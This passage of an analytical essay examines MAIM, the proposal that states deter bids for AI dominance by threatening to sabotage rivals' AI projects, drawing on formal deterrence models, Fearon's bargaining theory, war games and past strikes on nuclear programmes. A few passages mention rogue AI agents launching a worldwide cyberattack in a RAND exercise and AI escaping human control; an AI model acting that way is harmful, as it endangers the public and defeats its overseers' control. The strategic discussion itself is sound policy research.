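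Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a gap of a few months matters far more during a recursion. In the comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, even stealing a model counts as a maiming attack, because it too reduces the leader's advantage.

The nuclear objection is harder to answer. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear power, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Rendall and his coauthors are less sure, and add that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make governments quick to shoot in a crisis. Hendrycks and Khoja say only that a state with superintelligence "might" undermine nuclear deterrence. That may be enough for their purpose, because a rival could fear this without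 proof.

Mazarr doubts that superintelligence will arrive in a sudden leap. He expects it to emerge from a thousand incremental steps, with great progress in some fields and little in others, and he expects factories and laboratories to need years to turn it into practical advantages. No single moment would then give a state the chance to dominate the rest, so rivals would have no clear occasion to attack, but they would also have much less reason to. The doubts about nuclear disarmament also weaken the reason to attack. If a lead is worth less than MAIM's proponents think, rivals' threats of sabotage are less credible and the world has less need of them. Mazarr admits that leaders who believed in a sudden leap might still behave as MAIM predicts, even if they were wrong.

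### Mild attacks are believable and severe ones are potent

The fourth condition, credible capability, depends on what the attack is meant to achieve. MIRI expects the victim to notice trouble and limit the damage, if necessary by switching off the power. Because a country's chips differ in design and belong to different companies, a single attack would probably not reach them all. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most laboratories have lax security, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. These claims are compatible, because an attacker may need to hit only one target to interrupt a training run but many to keep its owner from resuming the work elsewhere.

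The fifth condition, credible will, varies in the opposite direction. Few people would be surprised to learn that a government had hacked a rival's laboratory, but a threat of missile strikes is harder to believe. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as unacceptable. This would have to change for the threat to work. Rendall and colleagues likewise find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over an apparently harmless activity in a country with nuclear weapons. They allow an exception if the rival's leading AI systems were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. The United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might take a similar risk to prevent a decisive shift in power.

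Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. This example shows that strategic thinking can change, but not that it would change in time. By the time the superpowers could destroy each other, their leaders had seen what a nuclear weapon does to a city. A recursion might offer no such demonstration until it was too late to attack. An attack may therefore be more believable if war has already begun for other reasons. Delaney suggests that strikes on American AI facilities would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

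Threats thus tend to be believable when they would do limited damage, and less believable when they are powerful enough to stop a determined leader. The escalation ladder is meant to solve this problem by letting a state prove its resolve one step at a time. MIRI agrees that it might help, but it only works if each attack succeeds well enough to make the threat of the next one believable.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that cyberattacks and covert sabotage may stop working. States will probably protect their most important projects better as the stakes rise. AI systems could find and repair software flaws in large numbers, and better surveillance could expose disloyal employees. Without these milder options, MAIM would rest solely on the threat of missiles. A government might then fire at a data centre in the mistaken belief that its rival was training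 a dangerous model there, perhaps because the rival had begun to hide its work.

This could happen without anyone breaking an agreement, since companies have their own reasons to keep out thieves. It could also happen to one country before the others, because a state with weak hackers might lose its covert options while a stronger one still had plenty. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer open war if they lost hope of disrupting the leading projects or stealing their models. They answer that strong protection would be slow and costly. That may hold in the near term, but it is less reassuring if the standoff has to last for years while AI gets better at cyber defence.

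### Whether giving up costs as much as being sabotaged

The sixth condition is that the threatened harm must outweigh the prize, and even a believable threat may not meet it. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state loses much the same thing whether it halts its AI programme or has it sabotaged. If so, the leading state might as well continue and hope that the attack fails or never comes.

The argument is strongest when the threat is precise sabotage late in a project. Suppose a leader owns chips worth $80 billion and needs to spend another $10 billion to finish a recursion. If it stops, it saves the $10 billion and can rent out the chips. If it continues and hackers ruin the work, it is only $10 billion worse off than if it had stopped, and a small chance of dominance could easily seem worth that much. If missiles destroy the chips, it is $90 billion worse off, not counting any deaths. Rehman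 and colleagues are therefore nearly right about an attack that ruins only the project, but wrong about one that destroys the data centre. The gap between stopping and being sabotaged is also larger at the start, before the leader has spent anything. But AI companies buy chips to serve customers whether or not they plan a recursion, so much of this spending would happen anyway.

A leader that stops while its rival continues may lose its lead as well as its programme, and could end up as the one dominated. MIRI notes that states have a very strong motive to pursue superintelligence if they fear that someone else might build it first. A threat of sabotage can overcome this fear only if the state making it also credibly promises to stop. Delaney thinks that China might make such a promise, because a government alarmed enough to attack American projects would probably accept limits on its own.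 It is much less likely to accept them if it fears only American power.

According to MIRI, strategists often regard deterrence by denial as more stable than deterrence by punishment, provided that denial can all but guarantee failure. The lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder are meant to deny the leader success, but they would probably only delay it. To compensate, a state would have to threaten things that the leader values apart from the project, which would turn MAIM into deterrence by punishment and increase the risk of war.

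Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence. Rivals could respond with increasing pressure and reserve their worst threats for the most dangerous methods, above all a recursion. The leading state might then choose a less risky route. Even if nobody attacked, it would have to spend money and effort on protection, leaving less for research. If it hardened its project and refused all talks, its rivals would at least know its intentions and could justify stronger measures.

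Some of this is plausible. A company that expects trouble if it removes its human researchers has a reason to keep them. The threat doesn't need an exact threshold to have this effect, as long as more automation clearly brings more danger. Slowing a project is useful if the rival catches up or the two sides use the time to negotiate, but otherwise it only delays the leader a little.

The argument about hardening is weaker. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave their projects exposed, so a threat that drives the leader to protect its projects damages the arrangement even if it slows research. Protection also doesn't prove hostile intent, since it keeps out thieves too. The main problem is that the reply sets a lower standard than deterrence, because a threat that makes a bid for dominance slower and more careful has not deterred it. Hendrycks and Khoja add that in practice no state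 would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected such a response, but this assumes that the threats are credible, which their critics doubt.

### How an opponent would weigh the risks

The seventh condition is that leaders take consequences into account, which doesn't require perfect rationality. MAIM probably meets this condition better than most of the others. MIRI points out that governments are often averse to risk. A leader might abandon a project that would probably fail at great expense, even if its expected payoff looked favourable.

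Leaders take larger risks when they are afraid, and uncertainty about superintelligence can make them either cautious or reckless. A government may also let private companies carry on because it fears that interfering would make it lose the race, without having decided to seek dominance. Wildeford and Delaney observe that domestic politics could make a settlement either harder or easier to reach. An American president who negotiated under Chinese threats might look weak, while public fear of war might push the government to settle. Delaney suggests that the president could avoid appearing to surrender by attributing the delay to American concerns about safety.

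### Which objections hit the description and which the recommendation

Wildeford and Delaney make a strong case against the claim that the world will work as MAIM describes. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, MAIM works only if governments already believe in it. The missing red lines and the doubts about governments' willingness to act count against the description for the same reason. They do less harm to the recommendation that governments communicate their red lines and build up the means of checking them. That recommendation fails on these points only if no amount of effort would produce a line that rivals can both recognise and monitor.

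The objections about potency apply to both. If sabotage can only delay a project, and stopping sets the leader back about as much as being sabotaged, then a leader that understood the situation perfectly might still go ahead, and better communication would not change that. The recommendation could still be defended as a way to buy time, but only if the time were worth the added risk of war. Doubts about whether a lead would be decisive also apply to both, since a lead that was not decisive would not pose the danger that was supposed to justify the threats.

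The warnings about hair triggers, mistaken strikes and a standoff that rests on missiles count only against recommending MAIM, because a dangerous standoff can still exist. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that poor intelligence could lead a frightened government to attack either way, and hope that agreed escalation ladders and inspections would make this less likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence outright, because they are unsure whether it carries a greater risk of nuclear escalation than an unrestrained race. They are also unsure how deterrence would affect AI safety. It would give researchers more time to learn to control advanced systems, but states might use that time to train AI systems to seek power over their rivals.

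The reply does not address the dangers that the policy itself would add. A government that publicly commits to sabotage, prepares for it and practises it is readier to attack than one that has only thought about it, and its rival has more reason to hide. The RAND critics conclude that states should make their AI industries harder to disable, which is the opposite of what MAIM recommends. Mazarr would add formal promises not to attack, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience to deter conflict. Governments can safely give up the threat of sabotage if these critics are right that the fear of a sudden leap is exaggerated, but otherwise a well-protected leader could complete its bid for dominance without interference.

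## What formal models and war games show

Many disagreements about MAIM are about quantities, such as how reliable sabotage would have to be or how much a lead is worth. Nobody can measure these yet, but a formal model can show which matter most. In war games, researchers watch what people choose when they play the parts of governments.

### When a leader races and when a rival strikes

The following model is only an illustration. It extends the earlier comparison of a leader's gains and losses, with new letters. Let *V* be the value of dominance to the leader, *q* the chance that sabotage stops its project for good, *P* the extra punishment it suffers in that case, and *C* the cost of the project. *S* is the value to the leader of not racing. If the project always succeeds unless sabotage stops it, a leader that weighs expected gains against losses races when

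(1 − *q*)*V* − *qP* − *C* > *S*

Suppose dominance is worth 100, the project takes 5 in resources and not racing is worth 10. If failure brings no punishment, the leader races unless *q*, the probability that sabotage stops the project, exceeds 0.85. A punishment of 50 for failure lowers this threshold to about 0.57. A saboteur with a 60% chance of stopping the project therefore can't deter the leader by denial alone, but it can if failure also brings that punishment.

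These figures assume that a leader that holds back is safe. If it expects its rival to build superintelligence instead, holding back might be worth −60, and racing is then better at every value of *q*, even with the punishment of 50. This result assumes that a leader whose project fails is safe from its rival, perhaps because sabotage has stopped the rival's project too. If the rival dominates the failed leader anyway, failure also brings a loss of 60. With the punishment of 50 added, the leader holds back if *q* exceeds about 0.74. Without the punishment, it holds back only if *q* exceeds 0.97, because it has little to lose by trying when its rival will dominate it either way.

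A threat of sabotage therefore works much better alongside a believable promise of restraint. Suppose holding back is worth −60 to the leader if its rival then wins, and 10 otherwise. If the leader puts the chance of a rival win at 10%, denial alone deters when *q* exceeds 0.92. If it puts the chance above about 21%, denial alone can't deter at all.

A rival's willingness to strike depends heavily on how likely it thinks the leader's project is to bring dominance. Striking is worthwhile for the rival if *rqL* is greater than *E*, where *r* is the chance that the project would bring dominance if nobody interfered, *L* is the rival's loss if it did, and *E* is the expected harm to the rival from striking, including the risk of war. With *q* at 0.6 and *L* at 100, the rival can accept an expected harm of up to 30 if it thinks the project has an even chance of bringing dominance, but only 6 if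 it puts the chance at one in ten. If a war would be ten times as bad for the rival as being dominated, and striking did it no other harm, it could accept a 3% risk of war in the first case and a 0.6% risk in the second.

The best moment for a rival to strike may come midway through the project. Suppose *r* rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as the project advances, while *q* falls from 0.9 to 0.1. A strike is worth 9 to the rival at either end, but 25 in the middle, when *q* and *r* are both 0.5. A rival that expects losses of 15 from striking would wait for the middle period and then attack. A leader that understood this would want to hide that period or get through it quickly.

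For deterrence to work, the rival must be willing to strike and the leader must expect to lose by racing. One condition can easily hold without the other. With *q* at 0.6, *r* at 0.5, *E* at 20 and no punishment, the rival strikes and the leader races anyway, so the attacks that MAIM predicts take place but don't deter the leader. Adding the punishment of 50 makes the leader hold back if it is sure the rival will strike. If it thinks there is a one in five chance that the rival won't, the overall chance that sabotage stops the project falls to 0.48, and the leader races again.

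### When an attack only delays the project

If sabotage delays a leader with a three-month lead by six months, the rival moves three months ahead. The victim then has the same reason to attack that the rival had. If the victim's attack also delays the rival by six months, the original leader regains its three-month lead and both projects are six months late.

If the attacks continue, their frequency matters as much as the damage each one does. If each side can set the other back six months once a year, both advance at half speed, and a project with two years left to run takes four. If they can do so twice a year, neither advances at all. Repeated delays can therefore add up to denial, as long as attackers find new openings as fast as their victims repair the damage. How long a real attack would delay a project is an engineering question.

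Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count this mutual slowdown as an advantage of deterrence, because an ordinary race speeds both sides up. But if the slowdown comes from actual attacks, the risk of war grows with each one. If each attack has a 2% chance of starting a war, ten attacks have about an 18% chance.

### Why states may fight when both would prefer a deal

Two governments that sabotage each other would both be better off agreeing to the same outcome without the sabotage. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational states ever fail to reach such agreements. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, the stronger would win a war 70% of the time, and each would suffer losses worth 10 from the fighting. The stronger state expects to gain 60 from a war and the weaker one 20. Any peaceful split that gives the stronger state between 60 and 80 would be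 better for both than war.

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states might still fight. One is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has a motive to bluff. AI makes this problem worse. As *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* observes, satellite images let analysts estimate a data centre's capacity but not learn what algorithms it is running.

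The other reason is the commitment problem. Two states may know of a deal they both prefer to war but not trust each other to keep it, because no higher authority will enforce it. Preventive war is Fearon's main example. In his model, a rising state proposes each year how to divide a prize, and a declining state either accepts or fights. The rising state can offer as much as it likes this year, but it can't commit to being as generous once it is stronger.

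Suppose the prize is worth 1 a year and both states value each year's prize at 90% of the previous year's, so the whole future is worth 10. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning a war today, but only a 5% chance from next year on. If it fights now, it can expect 5, minus the cost of the war. If it waits, it can get at most the whole prize this year, worth 1, plus close to nothing from fighting later, when it is very weak. It does better to fight now unless the war would cost it more than 4, or 40% of everything at stake.

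Fearon's general condition, which holds as long as the weakened state would still keep some share of the prize, is that the declining state attacks if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising state's chances of victory before and after the shift in power, *c* is the declining state's losses from war, and δ is the value of next year's prize relative to this year's. War is more attractive to the declining state when the shift is large and sudden, and less attractive when its losses would be high. For AI, this suggests that a rival would consider covert sabotage in response to a fairly modest shift in power, because its losses would be small. The losses from a nuclear war would exceed everything at stake, so even the prospect of domination would not justify starting one deliberately. Most of the danger comes from limited attacks that fall between these two and carry some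 risk of a much larger war.

The declining state in this model attacks because it fears the peace terms its stronger rival could later impose, not because it expects an invasion. In 1914 German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nothing would have held it to the promise once it was stronger. Fearon argues that this fear made Berlin much more willing to risk war, though he does not think it caused the First World War by itself. American assurances about superintelligence could face the same difficulty even if sincere. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates a more than 50% chance that a state with sole possession of superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, and notes that no outside pressure could then hold that state to its earlier treaties.

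The declining state has a commitment problem of its own. If it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting harsher terms, the rising state would gain nothing by growing stronger, and the declining state would have no need to fight now. Nuclear weapons partly solve this problem today, because even a much weaker state can credibly threaten to use them if its survival is at stake. A technology that could disarm such a state would bring the problem back.

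Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism underlies preventive war, preemptive attacks, and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. Fearon's example of the last is a dispute over strategic territory. Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more. Advanced chips could play a similar part in AI, because a government that gave them up to settle one dispute would be in a weaker position in the next.

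In Fearon's model, a rising state can sometimes avoid war by limiting its new strength or giving some of it away. European powers did something similar, called compensation, when a state that had gained territory let others make gains too. A leading AI power might share computing capacity or the benefits of its models, or keep its data centres exposed to attack, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests reliable lie detection for leaders who sign treaties, and AI systems that refuse to help their own country disempower others. Such systems would reassure a rival only if the rival could check that their owner had not retrained them or built others without the safeguard.

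### Fearon's case that AGI would not overturn nuclear deterrence

Fearon doubts that AGI would cause the kind of shift in power that makes preventive war rational. He uses the term broadly enough to include superintelligence. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

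A state that wanted to escape mutual nuclear vulnerability would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all its opponent's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to provide either. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right on the first attempt, because nobody could rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. Even a very capable AI would have no good way to estimate the odds of success.

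The opponent could also make the task harder by building decoys, isolating its command systems from outside networks, or choosing at random where to send its launchers. If sensors could find missile submarines anywhere in the oceans, it could put them in large inland lakes. If missile defences improved greatly, it could smuggle nuclear weapons into the other country or deliver them by undersea drone. Fearon notes that Russia's work on a nuclear-powered torpedo already seems to be partly a response to American missile defence.

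Economic power would not overcome this obstacle either. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. The much larger American arsenal hasn't given the United States any noticeable ability to make North Korea disarm. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength matter most. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk can prevail. An AI-driven economic boom would make a country stronger, but not necessarily willing to run greater risks.

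Fearon concludes that countries have little reason to launch preemptive attacks, or to sacrifice a great deal in a race, to prevent another country from getting AGI first. In the worked model, his argument implies a lower *r*, the chance that a project would bring dominance. If *r* is one in ten rather than one in two, the loss a rival should accept to stop the project falls from 30 to 6.

Fearon makes some exceptions. An AI able to control the minds of a country's leaders could defeat nearly any precaution, though he considers this fanciful. A state that could repair its own software flaws while disabling its opponent's military networks might gain a large temporary advantage in conventional war. Even a modest improvement in the odds that a first strike would succeed could make a crisis more dangerous, because each side would worry more about being struck first. Fearon also says he has no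 considered view on AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own, so his case addresses the fear of domination but not the fear that the leading state will lose control of its AI.

In another chapter of the volume, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than its actual capabilities. A government might attack because it wrongly expected AGI to let its rival disarm it. Mueller also points out that poor odds don't deter an attacker that would lose almost nothing by trying. In the worked model, if *E* is close to zero, a strike is worthwhile even when *r* and *q* are small. Deniable sabotage that exposes the attacker to little loss could therefore be common even if Fearon is right, although missile strikes would be very hard to justify.

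China might also not want to stop an American project. Mueller suggests its leaders might let the United States take the lead while they spy on the results and try to use the technology better. Sabotage would then delay the research they hoped to copy.

### Two countries choosing how fast to go

In the models so far, one side leads and the other decides whether to attack. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), instead considers two equal countries that each choose how fast to develop AGI. It covers the incentive to race and gives neither country the option to sabotage the other.

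Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a normal pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to safety. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives a smaller payoff of *B*. If both choose the same pace, they have equal chances of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

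A country that accelerates while its rival keeps to a normal pace gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) on average but incurs a shared loss of *c*. If the gain is larger than the loss, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. If the loss is larger, they face a coordination game, in which each does best by matching the other's pace. A country whose rival has accelerated incurs the shared loss anyway, so it no longer has that reason to be careful.

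The following table gives invented numbers for both cases, with *A* at 100, *B* at 20 and *x* at 0.3. With these values, acceleration brings an average gain of 16 before the shared cost.

| Shared cost | Both keep a normal pace | Only one accelerates | Both accelerate | Best choice for each country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 each | 66 for the faster country, 34 for the slower | 50 each | Accelerate, whatever the other does |
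| 20 | 60 each | 56 for the faster country, 24 for the slower | 40 each | Do the same as the other |

Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose repeatedly until one of them builds AGI. In each round without AGI, the countries earn returns from ordinary AI. If those returns are better at a normal pace, restraint can last even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. In the table's first row, the net temptation to accelerate is 6. If countries commit to one pace throughout and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint holds when it brings at least about 0.7 more per round from ordinary AI than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, the difference must be more than 6. By this reasoning, restraint becomes harder to maintain as AGI gets closer.

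Two countries can also each threaten to speed up AI development permanently if the other speeds up even once. Abraham and colleagues find that this can keep both at a normal pace if AGI is probably far off and both gain more by holding back than by racing. But neither country can punish a change of pace that it doesn't notice, so Abraham and colleagues stress the need for verification. They also acknowledge that real countries may differ in what they stand to gain, move at different times and disagree about the risks.

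Adding sabotage to their model suggests that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project. Suppose that, in the first row of the table, the threat of sabotage halves the advantage of accelerating, so that the slower country's chance of coming first rises from 0.3 to 0.4. The average gain from accelerating then falls from 16 to 8, which is less than the shared cost of 10. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game in which mutual restraint can last. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that merely slowing a determined state is worthwhile. This result requires each country to notice when the other accelerates, and not to sabotage the other when it doesn't.

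A rival may prefer to sabotage the other side whether or not that side bids for dominance. Under MAIM, sabotage is supposed to punish such a bid. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players that can sabotage each other. In its basic game, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

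Root finds that powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes each make the situation less stable. Conditions for cooperation begin to appear only when he adds cumulative dangers, such as misuse, proliferation and AI that escapes human control. Abraham and colleagues likewise find that a shared fear of catastrophe makes cooperation more stable. A danger that only one government recognises would not have the same effect.

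Repeated play can help the countries in one of the two RAND papers but harms them in the other. Fearon's example of two gunslingers may explain the difference. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can protect himself by promising to retaliate next time, because he would be dead. Repetition encourages cooperation only among players who can survive a betrayal. If superintelligence could permanently end a state's independence, that state could not rely on punishing its rival in a later round.

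### Whether mutual restraint can be an equilibrium

One objection to MAIM is that, unlike nuclear deterrence, it has no stable Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own. On this view, superintelligence is so valuable, perhaps infinitely so, that any state would rather try to build it than hold back, because sabotage might fail or only delay the project.

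The claim is wrong if taken literally. John Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and options has at least one equilibrium, if players may choose at random among their options. His theorem doesn't cover infinite payoffs, but these make expected values useless for comparing plans. A one in a million chance of an infinite prize has the same expected value as a certainty of it, so a state would have no reason to prefer a good plan to one that will almost certainly fail.

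In the worked model, mutual restraint can be an equilibrium, contrary to the serious version of the objection, but this depends on the numbers. Suppose two identical states can each sabotage the other, with *q* at 0.6 and a punishment of 50. If the other state holds back, racing is worth 5 and restraint 10, so restraint is better. If the other state races and is likely to win, restraint is worth −60, so racing is better. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both equilibria, as in the coordination game of Abraham and colleagues. MAIM can make mutual restraint possible, but each state must also expect the other to hold back.

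A larger prize makes restraint harder to sustain. If dominance is worth 1,000 instead of 100 and everything else stays the same, sabotage must succeed 94% of the time to deter, and at 10,000, more than 99% of the time. The objection is therefore nearly right about leaders who see superintelligence as an almost limitless prize. It is much weaker for a secure and wealthy state that could get many of AI's benefits without dominance, or that worries about losing control of what it builds.

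*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a different reason why deterrence might fail. The paper starts with a nuclear first strike that succeeds with probability π and brings a prize *V*. If the strike fails, the attacker suffers destruction *D*, and the attempt costs *I* either way. The attacker breaks even when

*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

With an even chance of success and a cost of 5, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least 110 when retaliation would do 100 in damage, or at least 1,010 when it would do 1,000. More destructive retaliation therefore makes a first strike less tempting. A secure arsenal strengthens this effect by making the chance of success, π, very small.

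In the paper's model of an AGI race, the expected damage from a disaster does not deter a state from racing. Waiting does not make a global catastrophe any less likely, so a state expects the same damage whether it waits or goes ahead, and the damage does not affect its choice. Even a government terrified of superintelligence might therefore race to build it.

This result depends on the assumption that waiting does nothing to reduce the danger. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, two countries avoid the shared cost if both keep a normal pace. MAIM is meant to restore deterrence in another way, by adding a harm that only the racing state would suffer. Such a punishment deters racing better than a general fear of catastrophe, but only if the rival would carry it out.

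### Exercises with human players

Formal models take the players' goals as given and leave out panic, misunderstood messages and newly invented options. Tabletop exercises allow for all of this because people play the governments and companies. A facilitator or a set of rules determines what happens after each move.

In Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about the race to advanced AI, usually four teams play technology companies and governments, such as those of the United States and China. The developers based their findings on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that the companies usually end up racing, and often neglect safety internally while emphasising it to governments. Governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying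 a transformative AI. The developers have become more worried about this over time. In their games, disruptions to chip supplies slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the situation less stable.

The developers published these findings in 2024, before MAIM had a name, so players thought of attacking a leading project without the proposal to prompt them. This modestly supports the claim that a rival would act, although the developers write only that it happened "sometimes", without giving the frequency or the circumstances.

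In two other exercises, *AI 2027* and *Superintelligence Rising*, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, according to MIRI's essay assessing MAIM. Both sides kept advancing, but more slowly. The essay's author had not yet seen a game in which unrestricted espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, but called the sample limited and did not say how many games were run.

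The pattern resembles the exchange of delays described earlier and the mutual sabotage in Root's basic game. It supports the prediction that rivals would attack, but counts against the claim that their attacks would stop a project. The prospect of sabotage evidently didn't deter these players from continuing either. MIRI describes the result as a stable dynamic, though it was a stable conflict rather than mutual restraint.

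*RAND's Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* describes one of RAND's exercises on how the American government might respond to an AI crisis. Participants played senior National Security Council officials who had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to find out who was responsible before shaping an international response. In a standoff based on covert sabotage, a government might blame a rival for an attack by a runaway AI, or mistake a rival's attack for an accident.

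*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a sequence of exercises in the same series. Participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had to respond to the development of an AGI, which depended on what they meant by "AGI". Those who thought that AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. The worked model would predict this, because a larger expected loss justifies a response with greater drawbacks. The result also suggests that the people most inclined to act forcefully might deliberate the least before doing so.

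None of these games can show how well sabotage would work. When a facilitator decides that a cyberattack has delayed China by three months, that figure is an assumption, and later moves depend on it. If the designers believed that sabotage could halt a project, the same players might reach a very different outcome. The observation that attacks slowed AI but never stopped it may therefore reflect the facilitators' views of data centres as much as the players' decisions.

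War games can't provide realistic odds of war. Players know that nobody will die, that the game will end in a few hours, and that a dramatic move may make it more interesting. They may also know far more about AI risk than a real cabinet would, or far less about nuclear strategy. A few dozen games with different players and scenarios can't yield a reliable rate of attack, and they provide even less evidence if the same facilitators ran most of them.

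Starting assumptions can also strongly affect the outcome. Organisers of one AI exercise have run a version in which the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI, and led an international agreement to pause development. In another version, China was the unusually competent and worried government, and it also considered American dominance unacceptable. Afterwards, a participant thought China could have played more boldly and pushed harder for an early deal. To learn whether the threat of sabotage deters anyone, researchers would have to run the same scenario many times and change only how well sabotage works, or how clearly each side says it will use it.

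## What past attacks on weapons programmes show

Players in a war game risk nothing, but governments have several times had to decide whether to attack a foreign weapons programme before it could threaten them. Most of the well-documented cases concern nuclear programmes. These cases are the closest historical evidence on how a state would treat a rival's bid for AI dominance, because they also involved weighing a future loss of power against the risk of war now.

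### How often states attack, and whom

*Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* (Fuhrmann) counts more than a dozen attacks between 1941 and about 2012 on the nuclear facilities of countries without nuclear weapons, most of them during wars already under way. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) finds only two peacetime strikes up to then, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

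The wartime attacks show how hard it can be to stop a programme even when the attacker no longer has to worry about starting a war. In 1942 British commandos failed to destroy a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. Bombers set its production back by a few months in November 1943. When Germany tried to ship the heavy water out in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it. In the 1991 Gulf War, American bombers missed some Iraqi nuclear facilities because Washington did not know where they were, or that they existed.

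*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Such attacks were more likely when the two states had previously been in violent conflict, when the country with the programme had a highly autocratic government, and when the two states' foreign policies diverged. Another team later reran the paper's data and code and got the same result for violent conflict, a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006 (95% confidence interval about 0.9 to 4.8). The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

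The prospect of military retaliation did not deter attackers in this study, and the prospect of international condemnation did not seem to either. This seems to support MAIM, but none of the targets in the data had nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's account of individual cases also gives these fears more weight. The United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences, and India spared a Pakistani plant partly because it expected condemnation. Perhaps such fears do little to stop governments from planning an attack but can still stop them from carrying it out.

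Two of the three conditions apply to the United States and China, which fought each other in Korea and have sharply different foreign policies. The third, that the target is autocratic, applies only to an American attack on a Chinese project. All the strikes on non-nuclear states in Fuhrmann's survey hit undemocratic countries, whereas most discussions of MAIM concern a possible Chinese attack on the United States.

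The peacetime raids also differ from the attacks MAIM predicts, in which the state that is behind strikes the one that is ahead. Israel already had nuclear weapons, though it has never admitted having them, and it struck countries that had none.

### Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007

Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Iranian jets had attacked it the year before and caused only minor damage. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored it, but Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed that Saddam Hussein would use it to make bombs. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq was at war with Iran and did not retaliate at the time.

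The raid took away Iraq's most obvious route to plutonium, and France refused to help the programme any further. But Saddam Hussein responded by starting a much larger secret effort to enrich uranium, which grew from a few hundred staff to several thousand. After the Gulf War, inspectors found it far more advanced than Western governments had realised. Iraq still had no bomb ten years after the raid, but it is unclear whether the raid was the reason, because nobody knows what Iraq would have done with the reactor. Fuhrmann cites evidence that strikes like this one delayed the programmes they targeted, but the political scientist Dan Reiter has disputed that they did much good.

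The clearest success was Israel's bombing in September 2007 of a reactor at al-Kibar that North Korea was helping Syria to build. Syria did not retaliate, and it bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep inspectors from learning about the plant. There is no public evidence that it restarted the project. Israel said nothing about the raid for years, which allowed the Syrian government to play it down. President George W. Bush had turned down an Israeli request for the United States to bomb the reactor because he expected "severe blowback", but few leaders condemned Israel afterwards.

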